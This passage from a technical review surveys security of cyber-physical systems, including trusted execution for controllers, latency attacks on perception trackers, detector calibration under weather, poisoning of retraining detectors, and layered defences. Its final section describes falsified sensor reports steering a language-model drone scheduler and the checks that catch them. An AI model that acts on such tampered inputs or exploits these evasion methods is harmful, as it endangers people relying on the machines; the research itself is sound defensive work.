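Habeeb and colleagues built a drone around a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and ran its flight controller in an enclave. Data reached the enclave at nearly 1 GiB per second, and throughput was 0% to 3% lower than for the same kind of task outside an enclave. Those figures are average speeds, but a flight controller depends on the longest delay. Malware in Linux could still slow an enclave by flooding the memory connection that Linux and the enclave share. Habeeb and colleagues leave this problem to other research.

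### Checking commands before they reach the motors

Trusted software can also check the commands a controller sends. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, hid malicious code in a small line-following rover, where it switched off a motor and stalled the rover. Their defence, SCATE, passes commands through the secure world before they reach the motors. Its rules list the commands allowed in each state. For example, if the rover is to the left of the line, it may only turn right.

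Each check requires a switch between the two worlds. The switch took about 66 ms on a Raspberry Pi running Linux, and 2 ms on a simulated microcontroller running FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system. The rover's controller ran on Linux every 200 ms and issued four commands each time. Checking all four took 261 ms, nearly all of it spent switching, so the controller missed its deadline. With two checks, it finished in time.

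SCATE picks two commands to check at random, because if it always checked the same two, an attacker could falsify the others. Engineers weight each command by importance, and the software calculates the selection probabilities assuming the attacker will respond in the most damaging way.

In one example, the controller issues three commands and has time to check two. SCATE checks the first and second in 25% of cycles, the second and third in 25%, and the first and third in 50%. It checks the second command half the time and each of the others 75% of the time. An attacker who falsifies the second command in five consecutive cycles has a 3% chance of escaping every check. However, the false command in the first of those cycles has a 50% chance of getting through.

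Random checking therefore suits machines that can tolerate an occasional bad command, such as a slow rover, but is a weaker defence where one command can do serious harm. Hasan and Mohan also tested SCATE on a flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump, and report that selective checking reduced overhead by 30% to 47%.

### When trusted code stops the clock

Some trusted code must run without interruption. One example is attestation, in which the secure world measures the machine's program memory to prove to a remote computer that nobody has altered it. If malware could interrupt the measurement, it could move into a part of memory that the secure world had already checked. If it could interrupt the installation of a software patch, it could alter the patch. The secure world prevents both attacks by blocking the normal world's interrupts until it finishes.

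In *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) show that this also disrupts the clock. A small real-time operating system keeps time by counting regular interrupts called ticks, and the hardware can store only one blocked tick. If ticks are *T* apart and the trusted code runs for a time *A*, starting *φ* after the last tick, the number lost is

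$$\max\left(0,\;\left\lfloor\frac{\varphi+A}{T}\right\rfloor-1\right)$$

For example, with ticks 1 ms apart, trusted code that starts 0.2 ms after a tick and runs for 5.5 ms blocks five ticks. The operating system receives only one of them afterwards, so its clock is 4 ms slow.

On a real microcontroller, installing a 128 KB patch left the clock about 2.9 seconds behind, and attestation left it 0.2 seconds behind. Shorter security checks can also make the clock miss ticks, and the errors add up over weeks of operation. In a motor-control test, the slow clock delayed control tasks and made the motor follow its target less accurately.

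In the team's solution, the secure world measures how long it has blocked the ticks. Before it hands back control, it corrects the operating system's clock and wakes any task whose start time has passed, since correcting the clock alone would leave those tasks waiting. The operating system needs no changes. The team found that the method restored normal motor control and reports no significant overhead.

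However, correcting the clock does not make up for missed control cycles. A drone whose controller runs 400 times a second would miss about 1,160 cycles during a 2.9-second patch, so it should be patched on the ground.

Another approach is to allow interruptions and record them. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which produces cryptographic proof that a sensor reading came from a particular unaltered program. Earlier systems of this kind had to run the program without interruption. PEARTS lets FreeRTOS run other tasks partway through, while the secure world monitors the paused program's memory and devices for interference. It also records where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted. PEARTS does not prevent delays, but the remote computer can use this record to reject a reading that took too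 long.

Isolation protects a defence's code, but a misleading scene can still cause errors. For example, an unaltered program can miss a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it. Neither a signed reading nor a PEARTS proof rules out a signal injected before the sensor digitised the reading. *CyFence* trusts readings that arrive over a car's internal network, and SCATE will approve a wrong turn if false data place the rover on the wrong side of the line.

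### Fitting a defence into the schedule

Real-time engineers describe a task by its worst-case execution time *C*, its period *P* (how often it runs) and its deadline. When several tasks share a processor core, the one with the highest priority runs first and can interrupt the others. The longest time that task *i* can take to finish, *R*<sub>i</sub>, is then the smallest solution of

$$R_i=C_i+\sum_{j}\left\lceil\frac{R_i}{P_j}\right\rceil C_j$$

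The sum covers every higher-priority task *j*, and the rounded-up fraction is the number of times that task can run before task *i* finishes. Task *i* is safe if *R*<sub>i</sub> is no longer than its deadline.

Suppose a robot has two tasks and its engineers want to add an attack detector:

| Task | Worst-case execution time | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors and estimating the state | 3 ms | 10 ms |
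| Control | 6 ms | 20 ms |
| Attack detector | 9 ms | 30 ms |

The sensor task has the highest priority. Without the detector, the control task finishes within 9 ms. If engineers give the detector higher priority than the control task so that it can check the data first, the control task can take 24 ms and miss its deadline. The three tasks together need only 90% of the processor's time, so engineers cannot see the problem from the average load.

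Ranking the detector below control solves the scheduling problem. Control again finishes within 9 ms, and the detector finishes within 30 ms, which is its deadline. But by then the controller may have acted twice on data that the detector was still checking. The engineers could avoid this with a faster detector or a second processor core. Pipelining, which PhySense uses, lets the software process more frames per second, but each frame still has to pass through every stage.

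These calculations are reliable only if the worst-case times are accurate. Engineers often measure those times on ordinary inputs, and an attacker may be able to create inputs that take much longer to process.

### Inputs that slow perception

A tracker compares each new detection with the objects it is already following, so *m* tracks and *n* detections may require *m* × *n* comparisons. An attack can fill the image with false objects, and because the tracker keeps lost tracks for a while, the false ones accumulate. If the software accepts up to 500 detections per frame and keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, it could hold about 15,000 tracks.

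*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first to attack detection and tracking together in this way. Across four perception systems, the attack slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. In one system, a frame took 1.08 seconds, almost all of the 1.1 seconds available to the car in the earlier example, which was travelling at 30 mph towards an obstacle 30 m ahead.

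The team then added the measured delays to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The car crashed in 95% of 80 runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks on the detector alone. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and altered the images digitally, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on a road.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey published in September, explain why a huge slowdown in one stage can have a much smaller effect on the whole system. If a stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *A* times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

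$$1+f(A-1)$$

On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, SlowTrack made tracking 43 times slower. Tracking normally took about 8% of the pipeline's total time, so the pipeline as a whole became about 4.5 times slower. Whether this causes an accident depends on how much time the car has to spare and what it does with a late result. A delayed camera result may also no longer match the latest LiDAR scan.

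The survey describes mixed evidence about attacks that try to slow object detectors. Many detectors produce several boxes for each object and then remove the overlapping ones, and early attacks flooded this removal step with false boxes. An independent evaluation of four such attacks found that they did not transfer between model versions, and concluded that they could not push the step past a limit of 100 to 500 ms on a graphics processor.

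Some newer detectors do not need to remove overlapping boxes, but the tracker that processes their output is still vulnerable. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked three of these detectors. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that the detectors took no longer than usual, but the trackers slowed down. With small image changes, the pipeline with one common tracker took up to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. With changes four times as large and a different tracker, the slowdown reached 13.5 times and every frame missed its deadline.

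The survey also cites a physical attack that used a projector to create false objects, with a reported average delay of 2.5 seconds and a 97% collision rate in simulation.

### Limiting the tracker's work

How well a limit on the number of objects works as a defence depends on where it is applied. Some detectors remove overlapping boxes before cutting the list to a maximum length. This limits how many detections reach the tracker in each frame, but only after the detector has done the extra work. Tracks can also still build up over many frames, which is why SlowTrack worked against a system with a limit of 500 detections.

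*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) limits how many detections and tracks can enter each of the three steps its tracker uses to match them. The team set these limits just above the numbers found in 99% of ordinary frames. In one test, the limits capped the tracker at 564 comparisons per frame, however many false objects the attacker created.

TrackShield also watches for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in new tracks or a fall in the share of tracks that find a match. It responds in two stages:

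1. If one frame looks abnormal, it accepts at most 15 new tracks in that frame.
2. If three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks that have at least two of three warning signs: they are very new, have few matches or have low confidence.

The team tested TrackShield on the Jetson with a deadline of 50 ms per frame. The Jetson could not meet a 33 ms deadline even without an attack, so testing at 33 ms would have been pointless.

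| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, fixed limits only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

*Results from Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues.*

TrackShield itself takes about 1 ms per frame. On ordinary video, it missed about 1% more of the real objects than the undefended tracker did. A more sensitive alarm setting made it delete new tracks almost constantly, and the tracking accuracy score fell from 57.6 to 17.4.

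TrackShield kept the tracker fast under attack and cut the number of false objects from about 190,000 to fewer than 50, but the tracker missed 99.8% of real objects, compared with 68% without the defence. New tracks always have two of the warning signs, so TrackShield deletes all of them while the alarm lasts, including the track of a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues argue that a poor result on time is better than a late one, because it gives backup systems a chance to respond. For this to work, the planner must receive the alarm as well as the tracks. Otherwise, a nearly empty list of objects would look like a nearly empty road. The car would also need another source of information, such as radar, or a recovery controller that can stop the car without the camera.

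TrackShield's limits protect only the matching steps. A second tracker analysed each detected object's appearance before those limits applied, and tracking a frame under attack still took 10.9 seconds with the defence, compared with 26.7 without it. The tests did not include an attacker who designed the images to get around TrackShield.

*TrackFlood* instead limits the detections before they enter the tracker. This nearly eliminated the slowdown from its weaker attack, but with one detector the limit let through only 42% of the detections in ordinary images. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains the detector to produce fewer false objects, using adversarial training that takes the computer's capacity into account. According to the survey, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small Jetson computer. Unlike a fixed limit, training cannot guarantee a maximum amount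 of work.

### Time budgets and ARES

A scheduler can also reserve time for the most important part of perception. *CF-DETR* (2025) splits object detection into a coarse pass, which must find safety-critical objects before the deadline, and an optional finer pass, which improves overall accuracy. When time is short, the system can skip the finer pass and lose some accuracy. It was designed for efficiency, not as a defence against attacks, but a security check could be split the same way, with a quick test on every frame and a fuller one when there is time.

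*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) applies a similar idea to adversarial patches. Some detectors can certify that a patch will not change certain results, but they need far more computing time than ordinary ones. ARES normally runs a fast detector with little protection and switches to a certifying one only when it detects an attack. One part of the software manages the tasks already running when the switch happens. Another assigns priorities and checks in advance that the tasks can meet their deadlines.

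*ARES* processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline. In tests with randomly generated task sets, it also increased the share that could meet their deadlines by 41% to 63%.

In normal operation, ARES runs without the robust detector's protection. A patch can affect the frames before the switch to the robust detector, and if the attack detector misses the patch, ARES never switches. After the switch, the robust detector leaves less processor time for additional frames or other tasks. An attacker could therefore slow the car's perception by repeatedly triggering the attack detector, even with a patch that would not have fooled the fast detector. The deadline analysis has to assume that the robust detector may run for a long time, and the car must be able to drive safely at the lower frame rate.

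## Keeping detectors accurate when sensing conditions change

ARES lowers its frame rate after an alarm, and other designs discard a sensor or stop the machine, so false alarms disrupt the machine's work. Engineers usually set a detector's threshold using recordings of normal operation. If the machine later operates in weather or light that those recordings lack (a distribution shift), the detector may raise too many alarms or miss attacks.

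### Why ordinary conditions resemble an attack

Many natural disturbances change the data in much the same way as an attack does.

| Condition | Effect on the data | Attack with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | Blur or hide fixed areas of the image | A patch |
| Glare | Saturates pixels | A bright light aimed at the camera |
| Darkness | Adds noise, and blur from longer exposures | Sound that disturbs the camera's stabiliser |
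| Vibration | Makes motion sensors oscillate | Sound at a resonant frequency |
| Sensor ageing | Shifts readings slowly in one direction | False data that grow slowly |
| Automatic exposure | Changes the brightness of the whole frame | Interference in the camera's wiring |

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey of drones, describes gusts that suddenly tilt the aircraft, ice that makes it heavier, and interference near power lines that disrupts satellite positioning. A drone carrying ice no longer responds to its rotors as the detector's model predicts, so the gap between predicted and measured motion (the residual) can grow even though every sensor works.

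Attackers can hide behind ordinary changes in sensing conditions, since a worn sensor and a slow attack can produce the same drift. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual-based detectors do not raise an alarm until such drift has built up. Raising the detection threshold to avoid false alarms in bad weather also makes it easier for attacks to go undetected, a trade-off that *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes.

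The detector in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) let an attacker shift a robot's measured position by only about 2 cm without raising an alarm. If the readings became five times as noisy and engineers raised the threshold in proportion, an attacker could shift the measured position by about 10 cm undetected.

### False alarms per hour

A detector running at 20 frames a second checks 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 72 false alarms an hour.

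A common remedy is to respond only after three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of false alarms in three given frames is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the machine would respond to a false alarm about once in 14,000 hours.

In rain, false alarms cluster because a drop on the lens stays there for many frames. Suppose the average rate is still 0.1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 72 false alarms an hour would then form about seven runs, and 81% of those runs would last the three frames needed to trigger a response. The machine would respond falsely almost six times an hour, and more often if rain also raised the average rate.

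Rain increases background radiation by bringing radon decay products to the ground. According to *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), a radiation detector with a fixed background model can keep raising false alarms for hours after the rain stops. In a 25-hour recording that included rain, a version that updated its background model raised far fewer false alarms.

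Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to a real attack. If the detector catches each attacked frame with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average wait in frames is

$$\frac{1+q+q^2}{q^3}$$

| Chance of catching an attacked frame | Average wait for one alarm | Average wait for three in a row | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 frame | 3 frames | 0.1 s |
| 90% | 1.1 frames | 3.7 frames | 0.13 s |
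| 50% | 2 frames | 14 frames | 0.6 s |
| 30% | 3.3 frames | 51 frames | 2.4 s |

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 30 mph towards a hidden obstacle 30 m away, had 22 frames before it needed to brake. The three-alarm rule adds little delay with a strong detector, but with one that catches half the attacked frames, it takes 14 of those 22 frames on average. An attacker who alters only two frames in every three would never trigger the rule, though the tracker might correct for such an intermittent attack.

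### A separate threshold for each condition

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how well separate thresholds work for an object detector. These thresholds determine which boxes count as real objects, so the errors are missed objects and false objects rather than missed attacks and false alarms, but the trade-off is similar.

They used a method called conformal risk control. For each kind of weather, it selects the highest confidence threshold *τ* that satisfies

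$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here *R̂* is the average share of objects missed in *n* labelled images, and *α* is the largest share the designer will accept. If *α* is 20%, the measured miss rate can be as high as 19.2% with 100 foggy images but only 11.1% with nine, so the threshold is more cautious for rare weather.

On real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a separate threshold for each condition missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects. With a single threshold for all four, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog. But the separate thresholds led to 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

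Keeping detectors accurate was much harder at night. On a second dataset, detectors using a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark. Resetting the threshold for night brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A new threshold can change the balance between missed objects and false detections, but it cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

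The car also has to identify the current conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images and could not reliably isolate fog. An attacker could also exploit this use of the camera by making a clear scene look foggy, which could switch the detector to a looser threshold. The same attack would be harder to use against a separate rain sensor or a weather report.

Taylor and colleagues propose judging each box by its estimated probability of being real. The user chooses *λ*, the number of false objects they would accept to avoid one miss, and the software keeps every box whose probability is at least 1/(1 + *λ*). For *λ* = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. But in foggy images, about 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the probabilities also need recalibrating when the weather changes.

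### What statistical calibration assumes

Engineers can calibrate an attack detector by running it on *n* normal recordings, ranking the anomaly scores from lowest to highest, and using the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold. The probability that a new normal recording causes a false alarm is then at most *α*, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Limiting false alarms to 0.1% this way takes at least 999 recordings.

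The guarantee requires the old and new recordings to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Neighbouring video frames do not meet this condition. A set of 999 consecutive frames covers only 50 seconds, perhaps all in the same rain shower. Calibrating separately for each combination of four kinds of weather, three light levels and three speeds would take about 36,000 suitably independent recordings.

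Another version, robust conformal prediction, allows the distribution to change by a limited amount. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulated cars with faulty LiDAR or heavier traffic than in training. The target failure rate of at most 10% requires a shift smaller than 0.1 on the method's scale. The estimated shift exceeded this limit in every setting, so the guarantee did not apply.

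Engineers can also calibrate on inputs they have attacked themselves. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that calibrating with a suitable attack makes a classifier's sets of possible answers more reliable under attack. This prepares the classifier for the attacks the engineers chose, but an attacker may use different ones.

### Designing for a range of noise distributions

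Many detectors are designed for Gaussian noise, in which large disturbances are very rare. With a threshold of three standard deviations, Gaussian noise causes false alarms in 0.27% of checks. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation causes false alarms in 1.4% of checks because it has heavier tails.

In *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng, Lan and Shang (2025) consider every distribution of disturbances within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the recorded ones. This distance is the average amount the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. They look for a detector that keeps false alarms below the target for the worst distribution in that range, while limiting how far an undetected attack could push the machine.

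The test used a simulated plant with three connected water tanks and Laplace disturbances.

| Target false-alarm rate | Gaussian design | Wasserstein design |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.02% | 1.26% |
| 5% | 13.32% | 4.85% |
| 10% | 18.35% | 7.06% |
| 20% | 26.27% | 16.57% |

*Measured false-alarm rates over 200,000 time points, from Feng and colleagues.*

The plant takes a reading every five seconds, so at the 3% target the Gaussian design would give 65 false alarms an hour and the Wasserstein design would give nine. However, a lower false-alarm target generally let an undetected attacker change the water levels more.

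The detector handled an unfamiliar shape of noise well, but the noise did not change between design and testing. The chosen distance was only 0.0029, while the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.1. Doubling the size of the disturbances would shift their distribution by at least 0.07, far more than the chosen distance. Engineers could choose a larger distance to cover storms, but the detector would then be less sensitive in calm weather.

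### Monitoring safety and recovering

In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) criticise a common response to distribution shift, which is to detect unfamiliar data and abstain from a decision. They argue that this can raise needless alarms, because unfamiliar data do not always make a system fail. In hospitals, too many alarms have led staff to stop responding, which endangers patients. Abstaining also leaves a machine without a decision when nobody is there to take over. Lin and Lee propose that software instead predict whether the machine is about to become unsafe, and repair unfamiliar data so that the machine can keep working.

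An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the first part of the argument. They trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass. The movements became very different from those in training, but the network usually kept the pole up.

Their safety monitor predicts a car's next five positions from its last five and calculates the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle, beyond the required distance. It raises an alarm if this gap is smaller than a safety margin. The software sets the margin so that a share *δ*<sub>t</sub> of past prediction errors would have exceeded it, and adjusts that share at every step:

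$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

The value *e*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used a target *δ* of 0.1 and a learning rate *γ* of 0.005. Each error that exceeds the margin lowers *δ*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each error that doesn't raises *δ*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one error in ten exceeds the margin.

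This adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change, but it guarantees only the long-run average rate of excessive errors, so those errors could all occur in the same storm. With these settings, the share of excessive errors over *T* steps is at most 0.1 + 21/*T*, which is about 20% after 200 steps and 11% after 2,100.

The monitor also saves situations it predicted badly and later trains additional prediction models on them.

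| Change from training | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR beams missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Noise added to LiDAR | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

*Share of safety violations predicted / share of alarms that were correct, in simulation, from Lin and colleagues.*

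When LiDAR beams were missing, adapting the margin did not help the monitor predict more violations, but retraining did. In heavy traffic, about 40% of the alarms were still false. Retraining took 80 passes through the saved data in the traffic test and 2,000 to 4,000 in the LiDAR tests. The monitor also has to collect situations it predicted badly before it can retrain, so retraining would help little in the first minutes of a storm.

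For the recovery half of the proposal, Lin and Lee describe a program that chooses a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make new images resemble the training data. The program partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers after changes in weather and image quality.

Both methods suit natural changes better than attacks. Lin and colleagues gave their monitor the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, but a real monitor would rely on the detector. If a patch hid a pedestrian from the detector, the monitor would calculate a safe gap to the remaining objects and raise no alarm. A patch may also change too little of the image to look unfamiliar, so the machine still needs consistency checks on the monitor's input. A US National Science Foundation project listed by FindGrants aims to use small racing cars and underwater vehicles to calculate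 how much different anomalies reduce confidence in a machine's safety.

### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Lin and colleagues' monitor receives the true gap five steps after each prediction. An attack detector rarely gets such feedback, because its readings don't come with labels showing which were false. If it adapts automatically, it must treat some unverified data as normal, and a patient attacker can supply those data.

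Suppose a detector accepts water levels within 0.2 m of a learned normal level, and each retraining moves that level a quarter of the way towards the new data. An attacker who always reports a level 0.2 m above the learned level raises it by 0.05 m each time. After 16 retrainings, the learned level is 0.8 m too high and the detector has not raised an alarm.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that an attacker can poison a neural network detector through its retraining. The network compresses and reconstructs short sequences of readings, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector and its retraining schedule. One of the paper's two methods moves the reported values part of the way towards the intended attack, and tries a smaller step if the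 detector would raise an alarm.

They used recordings from a small water treatment plant and simulated seven attacks that would overflow or drain a tank. When the detector examined two readings at a time, this method trained it to accept all seven, using between one and 11 altered sequences. But earlier the same year, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that a detector of the same type resisted all ten relevant attacks in the plant's dataset. The outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on the detector's settings and the test method.

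Vision models that adapt during use have a similar weakness. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites studies in which a few malicious images greatly reduced such a model's accuracy. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that the attack is harder than earlier work had claimed under the more realistic condition that the attacker cannot see other users' images. The attack worked best on models that adapted to every image without filtering, and less well on those that averaged their updates over time.

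### Limits on adaptation

Both water-plant studies retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alarm. This forces an attacker to change the data gradually, but it also keeps sudden natural changes out of the training data. For example, if readings during heavy rain raise alarms, the detector never learns to treat them as normal.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three further limits:

- **A lower threshold.** Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 made the attacker use more altered sequences and stopped many of the attacks. On the plant's recordings, the threshold could fall to 0.05 without false alarms, but the normal data covered only seven days. A full year of operation would probably need a higher one.
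- **Longer sequences.** When the detector examined 30 readings at a time instead of two, one attack took 32 altered sequences instead of one, and another failed completely. The detector's overall accuracy score fell slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828.
- **Two detectors.** The team ran one detector on short sequences and another on longer ones, and either could raise an alarm. On artificial signals, the attacker needed eight altered samples to mislead the first alone, five for the second alone and 62 for both together. That is about six times as much data as the original training set.

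These limits mainly slow attacks down. The researchers expected an attacker with unlimited time to succeed, except where the network's final layer could not produce the values the attack required. But a longer attack gives operators more chances to notice it, and natural changes in the plant can undo its effect.

How a detector discards old data also affects how well it withstands attacks. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024), a review of 65 papers, distinguishes "blind" adaptation, which updates the model on a schedule, from "informed" adaptation, which updates it only when there is a sign that conditions have changed. A blind detector that retrains on the last 24 hours of data will have discarded all its clean data after a day-long attack. An informed detector keeps clean data for longer, but an attacker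 may be able to fake the sign that triggers an update.

For drone fleets, *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) recommends signed updates and trusted validation data. Validation data containing only normal readings would not expose the water-plant attacks, because Kravchik and colleagues designed them to leave the detector's response to such readings unchanged. Replaying recorded attacks after every update would be a better test, although it would cover only known attacks.

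### Few tests in different weather and light

Researchers have tested attacks in varied conditions more often than they have tested defences, and the results differ. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, ran three attacks against three vehicle detectors in simulation and found similar results in different weather. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested a patch attack on roadside pedestrian detectors in sun, heavy rain, fog, foggy rain and clear night. The attack succeeded most often in foggy rain and at night, at a rate of 79%. Poor visibility may explain part of this, since it also makes pedestrians without a patch harder to detect. *DynamicPAE* (2024) found in simulation that snow and rain alone reduced detection precision only mildly.

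Few published tests compare a defence across several kinds of weather or light. The check that compares a robot arm's image with its joint sensor readings kept working when the simulated lighting changed. PhySense's road tests included darkness, mainly because it suited some of the attacks. DeLorean's wind tests, run without an attack, measured false alarms.

Poor shared tools and data are part of the reason. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which considers patches and natural noise together, says a lack of patch datasets holds back work on defences. *ALLUDE* (2026) provides a simulator with adjustable weather and lighting, because existing tools make it hard to compare attacks under realistic conditions.

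A fair test would run each defence in every condition, both with and without an attack. A detector that flagged every foggy frame would catch every attack in fog, so the runs without an attack would be needed to reveal its false alarms.

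## Whether the layers protect the whole system

Each of these defences covers one part of a machine, and the usual advice is to run several together, an approach called defence in depth. Part of its appeal is that one check can catch attacks that another misses. If the first check misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, only 1% get past both.

### When two checks miss the same attacks

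That figure is right only if the two checks' misses are independent. In general, the chance that checks A and B both miss an attack is

$$P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

The second factor is the share of A's missed attacks that B misses too. If that share is 50% instead of 10%, 5% of attacks get past both.

Two checks with no parts in common can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to detect and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 82% of them. Each check then misses 10% of all attacks, but 6.8% get past both checks, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

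Defences that share inputs or components are more likely to fail on the same attacks. One patch can fool two programs that analyse the same camera image, as FlyTrap's adaptive attack did with PercepGuard and PhySense. Two checks that use the same neural network to extract features inherit its errors. If an attacker controls the clock that a car's sensors follow, timestamp checks on the camera and the LiDAR will both accept old data.

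Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) point out in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that adding more sensors of the same type helps against random faults but not against an attacker who knows how to mislead that type. They propose combining different sensors and algorithms, with backup modules and a coordinator that watches every layer and switches to the backups. The coordinator is itself a shared part, and they acknowledge that an error there can spread through the whole vehicle. They tried some of these ideas on a QCar, a small research vehicle, by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software.

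Adaptive attackers pose a more basic problem, because a miss rate of 10% is an average over the attacks in a test, while a real attacker chooses which attack to use. If both checks reliably miss one attack and the attacker can find it, the combined miss rate is 100%. A second check may still make that attack harder to find or limit how much the attack can change. The largest undetected change is therefore a better measure of a layer than its detection rate, as with slow attacks on residual tests.

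Adding checks increases false alarms, whether or not the checks miss the same attacks. Five independent checks that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time will produce at least one false alarm in 4.9% of cases. Requiring both of two checks to raise an alarm before the machine responds would reduce false alarms, but if each check independently misses 10% of attacks, the machine would fail to respond to 19% of them.

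### Five layers on a simulated drone swarm

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, October 2026) tests a layered defence against attackers of increasing ability. In the simulation, three drones fly fixed routes over 20 ground sensors and collect data from them. Every five seconds, a language model reads a report on each sensor and chooses which sensor each drone should serve. Each report gives the sensor's backlog of data packets, remaining battery energy and path loss (how much its radio signal weakens on the way to the nearest drone).

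A sensor can hold 60 packets. Up to four new ones arrive in each five-second slot, and a successful visit removes up to 24. A mission's penalty is the number of packets lost to sensor overflow plus the number of failed transmissions. The attacker multiplies or divides the reported values by *κ*, normally 3, to make some sensors look urgent and others look as if they can wait.

The defence has five layers:

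1. **The source check** verifies a cryptographic tag and a counter on each report, and rejects values outside the physically possible range.
2. **The cross-check** compares the reported path loss with the value calculated from the drones' routes, and the reported energy with the sensor's record of past transmissions.
3. **The backlog check** tests whether the change in a sensor's backlog is possible, given how many packets the drones collected.
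4. **The schedule check** ignores the reports and examines the language model's decisions. It reassigns a drone if a sensor has gone unserved for more than 18 slots or if two sensors are taking too many of the visits.
5. **The fallback** keeps a tamper-evident log and replaces the language model with a simple scheduler when more than 60% of the last five slots have triggered a rejection.

Homaei and colleagues matched each layer with an attacker who could pass the layers before it, because removing one layer at a time would have revealed little about the later layers if the source check had already stopped the attack. An *interceptor* alters reports in transit but has no key to sign them. An *insider* controls the software that writes the reports, so the false reports carry valid tags. A *backlog attacker* is an insider who changes only the backlog, which the cross-check cannot predict. An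 *adaptive attacker* knows the first four layers and tries to stay within their limits.

### How much an attacker can change undetected

Homaei and colleagues calculated limits on *κ* before running any attacks. The limit for the source check comes from radio physics. A sensor directly below a drone at 100 m has a path loss of about 73 dB, and one in the far corner of the area has at most about 97 dB. An attacker who stays within this range can scale the path loss by at most 1.32. In the simulated layout, the true values were close to the edge of the range, and the average limit was only 1.02.

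However, the source check does not usefully limit how far an attacker can push values towards zero. An attacker can make a sensor's full battery appear nearly empty, so that the sensor looks urgent, or make a congested sensor appear idle.

The cross-check is limited by measurement noise. The path-loss readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 dB, and with 20 sensors the alarm threshold has to be about 1.9 dB to keep false alarms rare. At a path loss of 73.4 dB, this threshold corresponds to

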